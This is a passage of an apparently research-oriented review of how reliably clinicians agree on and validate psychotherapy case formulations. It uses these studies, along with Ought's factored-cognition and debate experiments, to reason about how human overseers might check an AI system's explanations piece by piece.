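In 1998, Shefler and Tishby made the alternatives harder to reject. Their clinicians summed up each of 15 patients in a "central issue" of two or three sentences, then wrote a plausible but less relevant alternative. The ICC for judges' accuracy ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.85 across patients, and agreement exceeded chance in only 10 of the 15 cases. The study differs from the Mount Zion work in other ways, so the harder alternatives may not fully explain the lower agreement.

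### Comparing matched and mismatched formulations

Other researchers let clinicians write freely and then measured how similar their formulations were. Raters receive two formulations of the same patient, or of different patients, without being told which, and score their similarity. If formulations of the same patient score higher, the writers must have captured something particular to that patient, because stock formulations that would suit anybody would score equally well in both kinds of pair.

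Perry and colleagues used this design in 1989 to test the idiographic conflict formulation, which describes one person's wishes, fears and the symptoms or compromises that result. Clinicians watched a videotaped interview, discussed it and wrote a formulation of four to eight pages, listing evidence for every assertion. A separate group wrote a second formulation of the same patient. Graduate students then compared the two formulations on a seven-point scale, and did the same for mismatched pairs, which described different patients. Some mismatched pairs made the test harder because the two patients had the same sex and diagnosis.

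Formulations of the same patient were rated more similar than either sort of mismatched pair, but their average rating was only 4.4, on a scale where 4 meant equal amounts of overlap and non-overlap and 5 meant definite overlap with some distinct disagreements. The students' ICCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. When Perry and colleagues removed the average differences between matched and mismatched pairs, the ICCs still ranged from 0.51 to 0.68, so easy mismatches had inflated them only slightly.

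Perry and colleagues thought that listing evidence may have kept the clinicians' inferences modest. Flinn and colleagues suggest that it could also discourage mental shortcuts and so improve agreement. Both ideas are reasonable, but nobody wrote formulations without evidence lists for comparison. Evidence lists would help someone checking Irene's formulation see which remarks support claim 4. They would not show that the same remarks support a rival belief unless the therapist also had to list evidence for that belief.

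The psychiatrist Mardi Horowitz developed a more structured method, the role-relationship model. Clinicians draw a diagram with four quadrants, for the relationship a patient desires, the one the patient dreads, a problematic compromise between them and a more adaptive compromise. Each quadrant contains a role for the self, a role for the other person and a script for what happens between them. In Irene's dreaded quadrant, she might be an exposed fraud facing a cold judge who reads out her mistakes and stops speaking to her.

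Tracy Eells and colleagues tested the method in 1995, in *The Role-Relationship Models Method*. Two teams, made up of twelve people at Yale and three in San Francisco, read transcripts of the first five sessions with two patients and built diagrams independently. They had agreed in advance which of each patient's relationships to cover, which removed a likely source of disagreement. The researchers turned the diagrams into sentences, and twenty graduate students compared them. Correctly matched diagrams were more similar than mismatched ones. The average ICCs were 0.74 for whole configurations and 0.89 for the individual models within them.

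Those ICCs pool all twenty students. The equivalent for one student is only about 0.12 for whole configurations and 0.29 for the individual models. These conversions are rough because the published figures are averages.

### When raters agree that formulations differ

High ICCs in these designs are also easy to misread because they measure agreement among the raters who compare formulations, not among the clinicians who write them. DeWitt and colleagues showed in 1983 how far these two kinds of agreement can differ. Two teams of three clinicians watched or listened to recorded interviews with 18 patients with severe grief reactions. For each patient, each team wrote a hypothesis about the central conflict and a set of signs that would indicate improvement. Other clinicians then rated how much the two teams' versions overlapped.

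The average rating was 3.6 out of 7, between "equal amounts of overlap and nonoverlap" and a grade for mostly different accounts. Spencer reports this as poor agreement. Flinn and colleagues, however, place the study among those with moderate reliability, citing single-rater ICCs of 0.74 for hypotheses and 0.72 for the signs of improvement. Those ICCs measure agreement among the raters, who agreed fairly well that the teams had written rather different formulations.

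The differences between DeWitt's teams also count against team formulation as a simple remedy. Flinn and colleagues expect it to raise agreement because colleagues can talk one another out of eccentric ideas before anyone compares the results, but DeWitt's teams had that opportunity. A team can settle its internal disagreements by adopting one member's idea, and another team may adopt a different one.

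In Sørbye and colleagues' study, seven psychodynamic clinicians listened to recorded interviews and independently wrote 425 formulations of 100 patients, using plain language rather than fixed categories. Unlike the clinicians in the earlier outpatient evaluation, they rarely left out the mechanism. An inferred mechanism appeared in 98% of the formulations and predisposing events in 99%. Precipitating events appeared in 83%, but one clinician included them only half the time. Experienced specialists may therefore not need a template to produce an explanation, though a template would have revealed that clinician's omissions.

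Raters who compared these formulations agreed less about mechanisms than about events. One pair of experienced raters had an ICC of 0.88 for the similarity of predisposing events and 0.77 for mechanisms. Another pair had ICCs of 0.85 and 0.62. Even deciding whether two texts propose the same mechanism therefore involves some judgement. "She fears exposure" and "she fears losing her father's love" could be two descriptions of one idea or two different explanations of Irene.

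### Cutting up a finished formulation

An overseer will usually have to divide an AI system's narrative into parts after it is written. Eells and colleagues did this with therapists' formulations in 2005. They gave 65 therapists six fictional cases and five minutes to think aloud about each one, which produced 390 transcripts. Judges cut the transcripts into "idea units", usually a sentence or less. Three coders then labelled each unit as descriptive, diagnostic, inferential or about treatment, and a label was accepted if two of them applied it.

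People can make and label these divisions consistently. The judges agreed on 87% of the divisions by the stricter of two formulas. Kappa was 0.81 for diagnostic labels, 0.69 for treatment, 0.62 for inferential and 0.61 for descriptive. The usual gap in agreement between descriptive and inferential material did not appear, probably because the coders had to recognise inferences but not judge them.

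Cutting a formulation into units can also remove its integrative claims. Suppose Irene's therapist says, "She checks every run because she thinks she's incompetent." A judge might produce one unit about the checking and another about the belief, and a checker could accept both without considering the "because". In 2011, Eells and colleagues returned to the same transcripts and counted how often therapists moved from a described fact to an inference. Experts did this more often than novices or other experienced therapists. Counting these moves preserves the order of the reasoning, but it does not test whether the facts justify the inferences.

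One study in Spencer's review did measure agreement on links between past and present. Critchfield and colleagues (2015) studied formulations from interpersonal reconstructive therapy, in which clinicians trace symptoms to "copy processes", the ways a patient repeats what happened with an important figure such as a parent. Seven undergraduates with about four weeks' training and 13 graduate trainees independently watched 90-minute interviews with 20 severely ill inpatients and filled in a template. Raters scored the templates on the key figures, the copy processes, the links from key figures to particular symptoms, and the copy process behind each link. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 for the undergraduates' formulations and from 0.75 to 0.90 for the trainees'.

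This is the best evidence among these studies that people can agree on something like claim 6, and they did not need years of experience to do so. But the interviewer, Lorna Benjamin, had developed the therapy and was interviewing in order to formulate. If she drew the connections out of the patients as they talked, the viewers may have been recording links they had heard rather than inferring them. The viewers had also all learned to look for the same sort of link. A viewer trained this way might readily agree that Irene now criticises herself as her father did, without considering whether she would have done so anyway.

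### The mannequin test

Matched formulations can show that writers share more than a stereotype, but they do not measure how much of the agreement comes from the stereotype. Comparing analysts who had read a patient's transcripts with analysts who had not comes closer to measuring this. *Can Analysts Agree?* (Caston, 1993) proposed a solution to the problem, and its second part (Caston and Martin, 1993) tested that solution on one patient, who had low self-esteem and difficulty feeling pleasure.

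The analysts rated statements about the patient in five domains:

- how conflicted the patient was during past events and while describing them;
- which impulses the patient defended against, and how;
- how those patterns appeared in the patient's feelings towards the analyst;
- links between the patient's past and present;
- the patient's inferred wishes.

Caston and Martin compared how judges ranked the statements and also checked whether the judges' scores on a nine-point scale fell within a two-point span. The table shows both measures, using the figures that Flinn and colleagues report. Higher values mean more agreement. The "textless" judges are the four who had not read the transcripts.

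| | Had read the transcripts | Readers compared with textless judges |
|---|---|---|
| Order, first four domains | 0.61 to 0.96 | 0.08 to 0.77 |
| Order, wishes | 0.02 to 0.91 | 0.31 to 0.87 |
| Close scores, first four domains | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| Close scores, wishes | 0.42 to 0.91 | 0.03 to 0.49 |

In most domains, the readers agreed with one another more than with the judges who worked without the text. Some of this agreement concerned integrative claims, since the first four domains include links between past and present. However, the figures pool four analysts and cover one patient.

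The results for wishes are harder to interpret. The readers' agreement about order fell as low as 0.02, lower than any figure in the comparison with judges who had no transcripts, yet their scores were often close. Perhaps they gave most of the wishes similar ratings, so that small differences were enough to change the order. An overseer who looked only at the order would conclude that reading the transcripts didn't help with wishes, but the closeness of the scores suggests that it did.

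The judges who worked without the transcripts also knew something about the case, because Caston and Martin had written the statements from the transcripts, and specific statements about a patient reveal a good deal. Someone who reads "Irene hides her mistakes because her father punished them with silence" learns about her father without seeing the notes. Some of the agreement that seems to come from a stereotype may come from such clues, so the test probably overstates how much analysts rely on stereotypes.

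### Agreement within a theory and between theories

The judges who had not read the transcripts shared a profession and a theory with the analysts who had. Collins and Messer (1991) compared groups with different theories. Stanley Messer's research group at Rutgers University had looked at cases that the Mount Zion group had formulated and disagreed with that group about what was driving the patients' problems. The two groups therefore selected one case from each group's archive and wrote plans for both patients, using the same four-part method.

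Agreement within each group was high. Spencer reports pooled ICCs of 0.81 to 0.93 for the Rutgers plans and 0.81 to 0.95 for the Mount Zion plans. The Rutgers plans were also stable. When the judges rated the statements again three months later, they kept 85% to 97% of their selected items for one patient and 90% to 96% for the other.

In *How Do We Decide Which of Two Case Formulations Is Correct?*, Messer (2021) recalls that "each group endorsed very different plans". The Mount Zion group thought the patients felt guilty about separating from other people because they feared it would harm those people. The Rutgers group, who followed Ronald Fairbairn's object relations theory, thought the patients were too dependent and found separation frightening. Messer gives no figure for the divergence and is describing his own study thirty years later. The high ICCs do not contradict his account,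 because they measure agreement within each group.

The study's design may have increased agreement within each group. Flinn and colleagues note that the researchers combined items from the two theories, which could have inflated reliability. A judge who believes in separation guilt can, on principle, give low ratings to statements about dependency, and colleagues with the same training will do the same. The rival theory's statements then work like the weak decoys in the earlier calculation, except that the other group considers them correct.

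Messer shows how easily this happens with another patient, Sharon, who keeps being drawn back to a former boyfriend. Her father had made it clear that he was hurt when she separated from him. A Mount Zion therapist could say that Sharon goes back because she fears hurting the boyfriend in the same way. An object relations therapist could say that she needs the boyfriend too much to stay away. A Freudian could point to her closeness to her father and say that guilt about defeating her mother in a contest for his affection stops her from staying with the boyfriend. Each therapist can cite facts from the case, and a panel from any one school might rate its own version highly and consistently.

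For an overseer, this means the choice of checkers can decide the verdict. Five checkers from one school might accept claim 6 about Irene with an ICC of 0.90, while five from another might reject it just as consistently. Mixing schools would lower the ICC but would at least expose the disagreement.

Messer describes two ways of thinking about such a conflict. In the first, a formulation has to correspond to the facts of a patient's history, so two incompatible accounts cannot both be right. In the second, a formulation is a narrative that makes sense of the facts, and several can be legitimate at once. The second view suits a therapist who wants a useful way to talk with Sharon, but it does not suit an overseer who needs to know whether a father's silences caused a belief. Messer himself favours the practical criterion of whose formulation better predicts which interventions help the patient.

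## Tests of formulations against predictions and treatment results

Messer's practical criterion suggests testing a formulation by what it predicts. Instead of checking the eight claims about Irene, an overseer could watch what happens to her. If the formulation is right, she should believe less strongly in her own incompetence after a few weeks without rechecking the payroll. This resembles outcome supervision of an AI system and has a similar weakness. A patient can recover even if the therapist's explanation is wrong, just as an AI system can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

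### Whether a formulation can be wrong

Butler's view that no single formulation of a case is correct seems to leave nothing to test. *Narrative Truth and Historical Truth* (1982), by the psychoanalyst Donald Spence, supports this view and names the two standards that Messer contrasts. An account has historical truth if it matches what happened, and narrative truth if patient and analyst find it a convincing story. Spence doubted that analysts could recover historical truth from what patients told them, because people reshape their memories when they put them into words and analysts listen with a theory in mind. He thought a good story could still help a patient. Claim 6 might help Irene by making sense of why a payroll error felt like a catastrophe, even if her father's silences did not cause the belief.

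But a formulation also contains claims that can prove false. The psychologist Gregory Mumma, in *Validity Issues in Cognitive-Behavioral Case Formulation* (2011), treats it as a two-part theory of one person. The measurement model covers what the person's problems are and how to measure them. The causal model covers the thoughts or beliefs that trigger the distress and keep it going. Butler also accepts that formulations can be tested. Spencer quotes an earlier work, from 1998, in which Butler calls a simple, clear formulation "more readily testable" than an overly complex one.

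If one therapist stresses Irene's workload and another stresses her belief, both can be partly right. But if one thinks that checking maintains the belief and the other thinks it is a harmless habit, they disagree about what would happen in a month when Irene checks less and her workload stays the same, and they can't both be right. Claims 6 and 7 are harder to test because nobody can rerun her childhood or the scene in December. For those two claims, Butler may be right in practice, even if only one account of what happened is true.

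### Accurate interpretations and patients' progress

An interpretation is a therapist's remark that offers the patient a new explanation for something they feel or do. If a formulation identifies what troubles a patient, interpretations that fit it should help more than those that don't. Silberschatz, Fretter and Curtis tested this in 1986 using the Mount Zion group's plans for three patients with depression or a related, longer-lasting low mood. Clinical judges rated how well each interpretation fitted the patient's plan, and the researchers measured how fully the patient engaged with their feelings afterwards. *A Systematic Review of the Association Between Interpretations and Immediate, Intermediate, and Distal Outcomes* (Zilcha-Mano, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations between fit and engagement of 0.54, 0.28 and 0.25 for the three patients. Squaring these gives the share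 of the variation in engagement that is associated with fit, which is about 29%, 8% and 6%.

The patient with the highest correlation had an excellent outcome from therapy, the patient with the next highest had a moderately good one, and the patient with the lowest had a poor one. That order is encouraging, but three patients would fall into it by chance one time in six. The patient with the poor outcome also responded somewhat better to accurate interpretations, so a better response during sessions does not guarantee recovery.

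Crits-Christoph, Cooper and Luborsky (1988) studied the results of whole therapies for 43 patients treated by 28 therapists. Judges compared each therapist's statements in two early sessions to the patient's core conflictual relationship theme. The accuracy of statements about the patient's wish and other people's responses correlated at 0.44 with improvement in general adjustment, and at 0.38 with the benefits that patients and therapists reported. For statements about the patient's own responses, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.16, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of this size.

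In the first result, the wish apparently helped to predict who got better, even though it is one of the parts on which judges agree least. But the score combined wishes with other people's responses, so the wishes may have contributed little.

In both studies, an interpretation counted as "accurate" if it matched the researchers' formulation. If the formulations had been arbitrary, a match should not have predicted outcomes, so the correlations are some evidence for the formulations as well as for the therapists. But the correlations could also arise because patients who describe their relationships clearly are both easier to interpret and more likely to recover, and Zilcha-Mano and colleagues note that earlier reviewers could not show that accuracy caused the better outcomes. If most patients want acceptance and expect rejection, a stock theme might predict outcomes as well as an individual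 formulation does. Researchers could test this by scoring each therapist's remarks against another patient's theme and checking whether the correlation remains.

Only these two of the 18 studies in the review measured accuracy. Most of the others measured how much therapists interpreted. Zilcha-Mano, Keefe and colleagues (2023), in *Is the Use of Interpretations Associated With Treatment Outcome?*, pooled 16 such results from 897 patients and found a correlation of −0.23, meaning that more interpretation went with fewer symptoms. That figure covers both right and wrong interpretations. Individual studies also conflict. In one comparison of ten successful and ten unsuccessful cases, therapists interpreted more in the unsuccessful ones, perhaps because they tried harder with patients who were not improving.

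The same method can compare two theories. Tishby and Messer (1995), in *The relationship between plan compatibility of therapist interventions and patient progress*, scored therapists' remarks against both a Mount Zion plan and an object relations plan, and compared how well each score predicted progress. Raters applied both plans reliably, so reliability could not show which was better. Comparing predictions could, but if a therapist favoured one theory, there would be fewer chances to test the other.

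### Trials of individually formulated treatment

Researchers can remove much of the doubt about cause by assigning patients to treatments at random, as Dietmar Schulte and colleagues did in 1992 with 120 people who had phobias. One group received a standardised treatment based on exposure, in which patients face what they fear. In a second group, therapists designed a treatment for each patient from an analysis of that patient's problems. Each patient in a third group received a treatment designed for someone in the second. The third group served much the same purpose as Caston and Martin's judges who had no transcripts, because it showed how well a plan works when it is not based on the patient's own problems. The standardised treatment did best, and the tailored plans had no clear advantage over the borrowed ones.

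This result counts against using a formulation to choose a treatment for a phobia, but it does not show that the therapists' explanations were false. Exposure works for most phobias however they began, so a true account of why someone fears dogs may add nothing to the treatment, and a therapist who pursues it may spend less time on exposure. Two other trials from the same period were less unfavourable to individualised treatment. Emmelkamp and colleagues (1994) found little difference between individualised and standardised therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Jacobson and colleagues (1989) found that couples did equally well by the end of structured and flexible marital therapy, but that those in flexible therapy kept their gains better.

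Advocates of formulation recommend it mainly for complicated cases, where no standard treatment is an obvious choice, and the evidence there is thin. Bieling and Kuyken complained in 2003 of "limited evidence linking case formulation with outcome", and Spencer still found a notable lack of it two decades later. She describes three studies of people with psychosis or at risk of it:

- Chadwick and colleagues (2003) found no relationship between formulation and the results of therapy.
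- Dudley and colleagues (2007) found that a group of techniques that included formulation predicted a good response, but could not tell cause from consequence.
- Flach and colleagues (2015) analysed a trial in which 55% of patients in therapy had received a formulation. They estimated that it lowered scores on a scale of at-risk symptoms by 23 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 44.

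Flach and colleagues' study is the strongest of the three because its method allows for unmeasured differences between patients, but the interval around its estimate is wide enough to include an effect of almost any size. All three studies recorded whether therapists made a formulation, but not whether the formulation was right. Drawing a diagram together might help a patient by giving the sessions structure, whatever the diagram contains.

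More recent research on tailoring treatment often replaces the clinician's story with a personal network, a diagram of how one person's symptoms and circumstances affect one another. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (Ong, Arnaout and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that personalised treatment adds value, and promising results from treatments aimed at particular points in these networks. However, if researchers calculate the network from a patient's daily ratings, good results support that procedure directly and therapists' written formulations only indirectly.

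A single patient's recovery is weak evidence about whether the formulation is right. Suppose Irene has a 70% chance of improving by the summer if her formulation is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong, since people often recover with time and sympathetic attention. Her improvement would then favour the formulation by only 1.4 to 1 (0.7 / 0.5), raising the probability that it is right from 50% to 58%. If the firm also hires a second clerk in May, the improvement may favour the workload explanation instead. The overseer would also have to wait months for this evidence.

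### The ACTION trial

Spencer also asked whether the timing of a formulation matters. ACTION was a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for people with schizophrenia and related disorders who had chosen not to take antipsychotic drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 37 people to therapy plus usual care and 37 to usual care alone. After each session, therapists recorded what the session had covered. In at least one of their first four sessions, 12 of the 37 people in the therapy group had worked on a longitudinal formulation, which traces problems back to early experience.

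The comparison group had no therapy, so Spencer used their characteristics at the start, such as sex and trial site, to estimate who among them would have received an early longitudinal formulation. She then compared therapy patients with and without an early longitudinal formulation to similar people in the comparison group. At 18 months, therapy had lowered symptom scores, which range from 30 to 210, by 6.5 points among patients with an early longitudinal formulation and by 15.3 points among the rest, but neither reduction was statistically significant. Spencer calls this a tentative signal that therapists can explore the past too soon, perhaps because they stir up painful memories or leave too little time for what keeps the problem going. Spencer, McMenamin and colleagues (2018) published the same result as exploratory in a letter, *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for antipsychotic-free schizophrenia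 spectrum disorders*.

The signal is even weaker than this caution suggests, because the published numbers are inconsistent with each other. The confidence intervals appear to have been calculated from standard errors, in which case each estimate should be at the centre of its interval.

| | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval | Centre of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early longitudinal formulation | −6.54 | −37.24 to 6.68 | −15.28 |
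| No early longitudinal formulation | −15.28 | −25.72 to 12.63 | −6.55 |

Each interval is centred on the other group's estimate, and the p-values match the intervals. Somebody probably swapped either the two estimates or everything else in the two rows. If the estimates were swapped, patients who explored their past early did better than the rest. The letter gives the first interval but still describes the effect as poorer, so it does not settle which swap happened. Only 17 of the 37 patients in therapy had an 18-month score, nine with an early longitudinal formulation and eight without.

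Even if a larger trial confirmed Spencer's suspicion, that would not make the formulations false. Claim 6, for example, could be true and still upset Irene if her therapist raised it in the second session.

### Predictions about one person

Mumma derives predictions from one person's formulation and tests them on repeated measurements of that person. Mumma and Fluck (2016), in *How valid is your case formulation?*, demonstrate this with an adult at a training clinic who had generalised anxiety and recurrent depression. The client filled in a short questionnaire, written for them alone, at the end of each of 28 days. Mumma and Fluck first check whether the questions measure distinct things, since a question about a particular belief is of little use if the answers only reflect general distress. They then test whether particular thoughts and particular kinds of distress occur together as the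 clinician predicted. Most of the statistics are simple enough to calculate on a worksheet.

Irene could do the same for 28 working days. Each evening she rates from 0 to 10 how strongly she believed "I am incompetent" that day and how distressed she was, and she notes whether her workload was light or heavy. Her formulation predicts that she will be more distressed on days when the belief is strong. But the workload explanation might predict that too, if busy days also make her feel incompetent. Suppose the belief does no harm at all, and her distress averages 7 on heavy days and 3 on light ones. Of the 14 days when the belief is strong, 10 are heavy; of the 14 when it is weak, only 4 are. Her average distress is then:

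strong belief: (10 × 7 + 4 × 3) / 14 ≈ 5.9

weak belief: (4 × 7 + 10 × 3) / 14 ≈ 4.1

The belief seems to add nearly two points of distress but actually adds none. The therapist therefore needs to predict more specifically that, on equally busy days, Irene will be more distressed when the belief is strong than when it is weak. If workload explains all of the belief's apparent effect, that difference should be close to zero.

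The therapist should write down the prediction before Irene starts, including how large a difference would count. This matters even more for claim 8. Irene will probably feel worse the evening she first releases a payroll run after a single check, and claim 8 implies only that the belief will weaken after she has done this many times. A therapist who had not specified this in advance could treat either result as a success.

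Even a clear difference would not show that the belief causes the distress, because distress can also make people doubt themselves. Irene could rate the belief each morning and her distress each evening, which would at least show which came first. If the prediction failed, the therapist could blame the question instead of the formulation, arguing that "I am incompetent" might be the wrong wording and that Irene really fears being shouted at. That defence is reasonable once, but a therapist who rewords the belief after every failure no longer has a testable formulation.

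Twenty-eight days is also a small sample. If the correlation between belief and distress were 0.4, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.67. With 100 days, it would run from about 0.22 to 0.55. Both ranges are too narrow because they are calculated as if the days were independent, when distress often carries over from one day to the next. Ong and colleagues cite simulations in which a reliable network for one person requires at least 100 observations. The usual statistics also assume that the relationships between symptoms stay the same, but Irene's therapist is trying to change them.

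*Comparing the Validity of Alternative Cognitive Case Formulations* (Mumma and Mooney, 2007) used daily ratings to compare two independently written formulations of the same patient. The formulations differed in the beliefs they attributed to the patient and in how those beliefs should relate to distress. This design is more useful to an overseer than a test of one formulation alone, because many explanations will fit a patient's daily ratings moderately well. An AI system could write both a formulation and its most plausible rival, and the overseer could then look for a day on which their predictions differ.

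Ong and colleagues recently tried to avoid the burden of daily questionnaires by using language models to draw networks from transcripts of therapy sessions. They had people rate the results and found the networks broadly consistent with data from the original treatment study. They did not test whether the networks improve treatment. A network drawn from transcripts depends on what the therapist chose to ask about, as Irene's interview notes do, so someone would still need to compare its links with later measurements.

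A successful prediction supports only the claims it relied on. Two therapists might agree that Irene believes she is incompetent and that her checking maintains this belief, but one traces the belief to her father and the other to a humiliating first job. Both would predict the same diary entries, so the likelihood ratio between their explanations is 1, and even a year of perfect predictions would not change the odds on claim 6.

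## Experiments on people who judge or reason in parts

A clinician who formulates a case gathers facts and then combines them. Psychologists have studied the second step since at least the 1940s, mostly by comparing an expert's prediction with a simple formula's. Later experiments had people rate the parts of something before the whole, or work on fragments of a problem without seeing all of it. Many of these experiments had a known answer to check the results against, which the studies of case formulation lack.

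### Combining facts by rule or by impression

Paul Meehl, a psychologist and practising therapist, compared two methods of prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In the clinical method, a person considers the facts and forms a judgement, sometimes after discussing the case with colleagues. In the statistical or mechanical method, a formula turns the facts into a prediction in the same way every time. For instance, a clinic could predict which patients will drop out of therapy by giving each patient one point for every missed appointment and one for every earlier treatment left unfinished.

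Formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl counted 136 studies in a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and said no more than 5% favoured the clinician. Clinicians did relatively worse when their information included an interview, the therapist's main source on Irene.

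*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of job applicants and students to compare experts' predictions with those of a formula. The experts always had at least roughly the same information as the formula, and often more. The table gives the average correlation between each method's predictions and what happened later.

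| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, someone choosing between two applicants would pick the better worker about 65% of the time with the formula and 59% with the expert's impression. The formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the most cautious estimate of how well a formula carries over to new applicants. In one small sample of 38 students, faculty ratings did much better than the formula (0.74 against 0.54).

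Kuncel and colleagues blame experts' inconsistent weighting of information. An expert may weight work history heavily for one applicant and the interview heavily for the next, and these changes usually make the predictions worse. In earlier research, a formula that used an expert's own average weights tended to predict better than the expert did. People seem to be good at collecting information but less good at combining it.

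In all these studies, the outcome to be predicted was defined in advance and could be looked up later. There is no large set of clients whose core beliefs are known, so nobody can work out which facts should count towards claim 4, or by how much. A formula could probably predict whether Irene will still be sleeping badly in July at least as well as her therapist could, but it would not explain why she was sleeping badly.

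The research does support calculating the final probability by rule. I infer that a checker who has given conditional probabilities to claims 4 to 8 should multiply them and not replace the result with a general feeling about the story, though none of these studies involved combining the steps of an explanation. The checker would still need the whole file to estimate the probabilities, because the likelihood that Irene's father caused her belief depends on what else could have caused it.

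### Rating the parts before the whole

The US National Institutes of Health once declined to have reviewers rate grant proposals on separate criteria, saying nobody had tested such ratings with scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, therefore tested them at scientific conventions. Some participants gave each talk a single overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria. In four of six sessions, raters who used the separate criteria agreed with each other more than those who gave a single rating, and three of those differences were statistically significant. Separate ratings also produced more agreement in a second experiment, with posters, but not significantly.

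Some of this gain may arise only because a total of five imperfect ratings is usually steadier than one. The experiments also measured agreement rather than accuracy, because no one knew which talks were really the best.

*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies that compared people's ratings with their own choices. Participants rated colleges or job applicants, either as a whole or one characteristic at a time, and also chose between them in pairs. In one experiment, the combined separate ratings matched the paired choices better than overall ratings did when there were 10 items to rate, but not when there were 60. Participants in all three studies preferred to give overall ratings. The researchers suspected that appealing but illegitimate considerations influence overall ratings more easily,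 and their third study gave this some support. An overall rating of Irene's formulation could similarly be influenced by how moving the dinner-table scene is.

Separate ratings also let an overseer divide the work by attribute instead of by case. Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022) compare these arrangements in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, giving each evaluator either a few whole applicants or one attribute of many applicants. An evaluator who sees only a few applicants has little sense of what is normal, and irrelevant facts about a person can influence the rating. Neither arrangement is always more accurate. One checker could compare the descriptive claims in fifty formulations with the clients' notes and become quick and consistent at it. This would work badly for claim 4, because the checker would have to read most of fifty interviews.

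In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) built a procedure for company boards on the same idea, called the mediating assessments protocol. It is meant for decisions such as whether to buy a competitor and has three main stages.

1. Before they weigh the evidence, the decision-makers list the few assessments on which the decision should depend.
2. They make each assessment separately, from the facts relevant to it, and try to keep one from influencing another.
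3. They look at all the assessments together and only then reach an overall judgement.

The last stage leaves room for intuition. Kahneman said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald that the purpose was "basically to delay intuition". Support for the protocol comes from research on job interviews, where interviewers who form a general impression early predict performance poorly. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman recalls an interview he designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s, in which interviewers rated six traits one at a time, then closed their eyes and gave a general impression. That impression predicted a recruit's success about as well as the sum of the six ratings. However, good results from structured interviews do not show how much the protocol improves a board's decisions, which are rarer and harder to score.

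People can set aside a general impression in some conditions. Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, found that first impressions swayed raters who marked single essays. Raters who marked portfolios of several essays set their first impressions aside and averaged the quality of the pieces quite accurately. But the portfolios were more standardised than usual, and averaging is an easy way to combine parts. The claims in a case formulation depend on one another, so a strong claim cannot make up for a false one.

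An overseer could adapt the protocol to Irene's case by choosing the topics before reading the formulation: her habits, beliefs, history and working conditions. Somebody would then have to assess her workload even though the therapist left it out. Different people could assess her habits and her working conditions, but whoever decides in the last stage which topic best explains her trouble needs all the assessments.

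### Ten minutes each

Every participant in the rating studies could see what they were judging. Ought removed that advantage in its tests of factored cognition, the idea that people can do hard thinking by dividing it into many small tasks.

In one relay experiment, programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require both some insight and a working program. Each person had ten minutes, then passed on notes and code to someone new. Ought (2018) reported that 98 people signed up and spent about 47 hours on 40 problems, of which they solved four. Only 25 of the problems had received at least five turns, so many of the failures were unfinished attempts.

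Some players spent all ten minutes reading what earlier players had tried. The most useful notes contained a next step that players could take without understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players and failed at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code, which nobody could find in ten minutes. Ought did not blame decomposition alone, because players varied greatly in skill and some could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time.

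In a second series, groups of seven to ten people worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by splitting them into subquestions. In most sessions each person had 90 seconds per subquestion. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one or two hours, and they finished only a few. Ought thought that participants could learn to solve them reliably with more time, and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also concluded that limiting how much people read would be better than limiting their time, because the time pressure may have made the problems harder.

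By 2019 Ought had switched from producing answers in parts to evaluating them in parts, partly because it thought checking a solution was often easier than finding it (*What we do and why*, 2019). In its experiments, a judge had to decide what an album reviewer thought of the music, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One of them was trying to trick the judge, but neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question went to another judge, who had to choose between the two experts' answers in the same way.

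Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One question about an album grew to 42 subquestions and still had no answer after two months and 195 separate assignments. Ought had expected participants to discover good ways of questioning the experts as they played, but most of the tactics participants found were suited only to this game. Ought later had the two experts agree on one branch to pursue, which made the games shorter.

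*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judges had not read. Judges chose the right answer significantly more often after a debate than after hearing one adviser, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. This suggests that people can judge a text they have not read if someone points out what the other side has left out. It is weaker evidence for decomposition, because a single judge followed each exchange in full.

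### Judging film reviews from fragments

Ought's last human experiment in the series comes closest to checking a formulation. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) asked whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell whether a claim about one of Roger Ebert's film reviews was true.

An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. Either way, the expert then built an argument for it from subclaims, each supported by quotations. A second expert read the review and chose quotations that might undermine each step.

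The judges worked without seeing the review. Some read the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttal quotations, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

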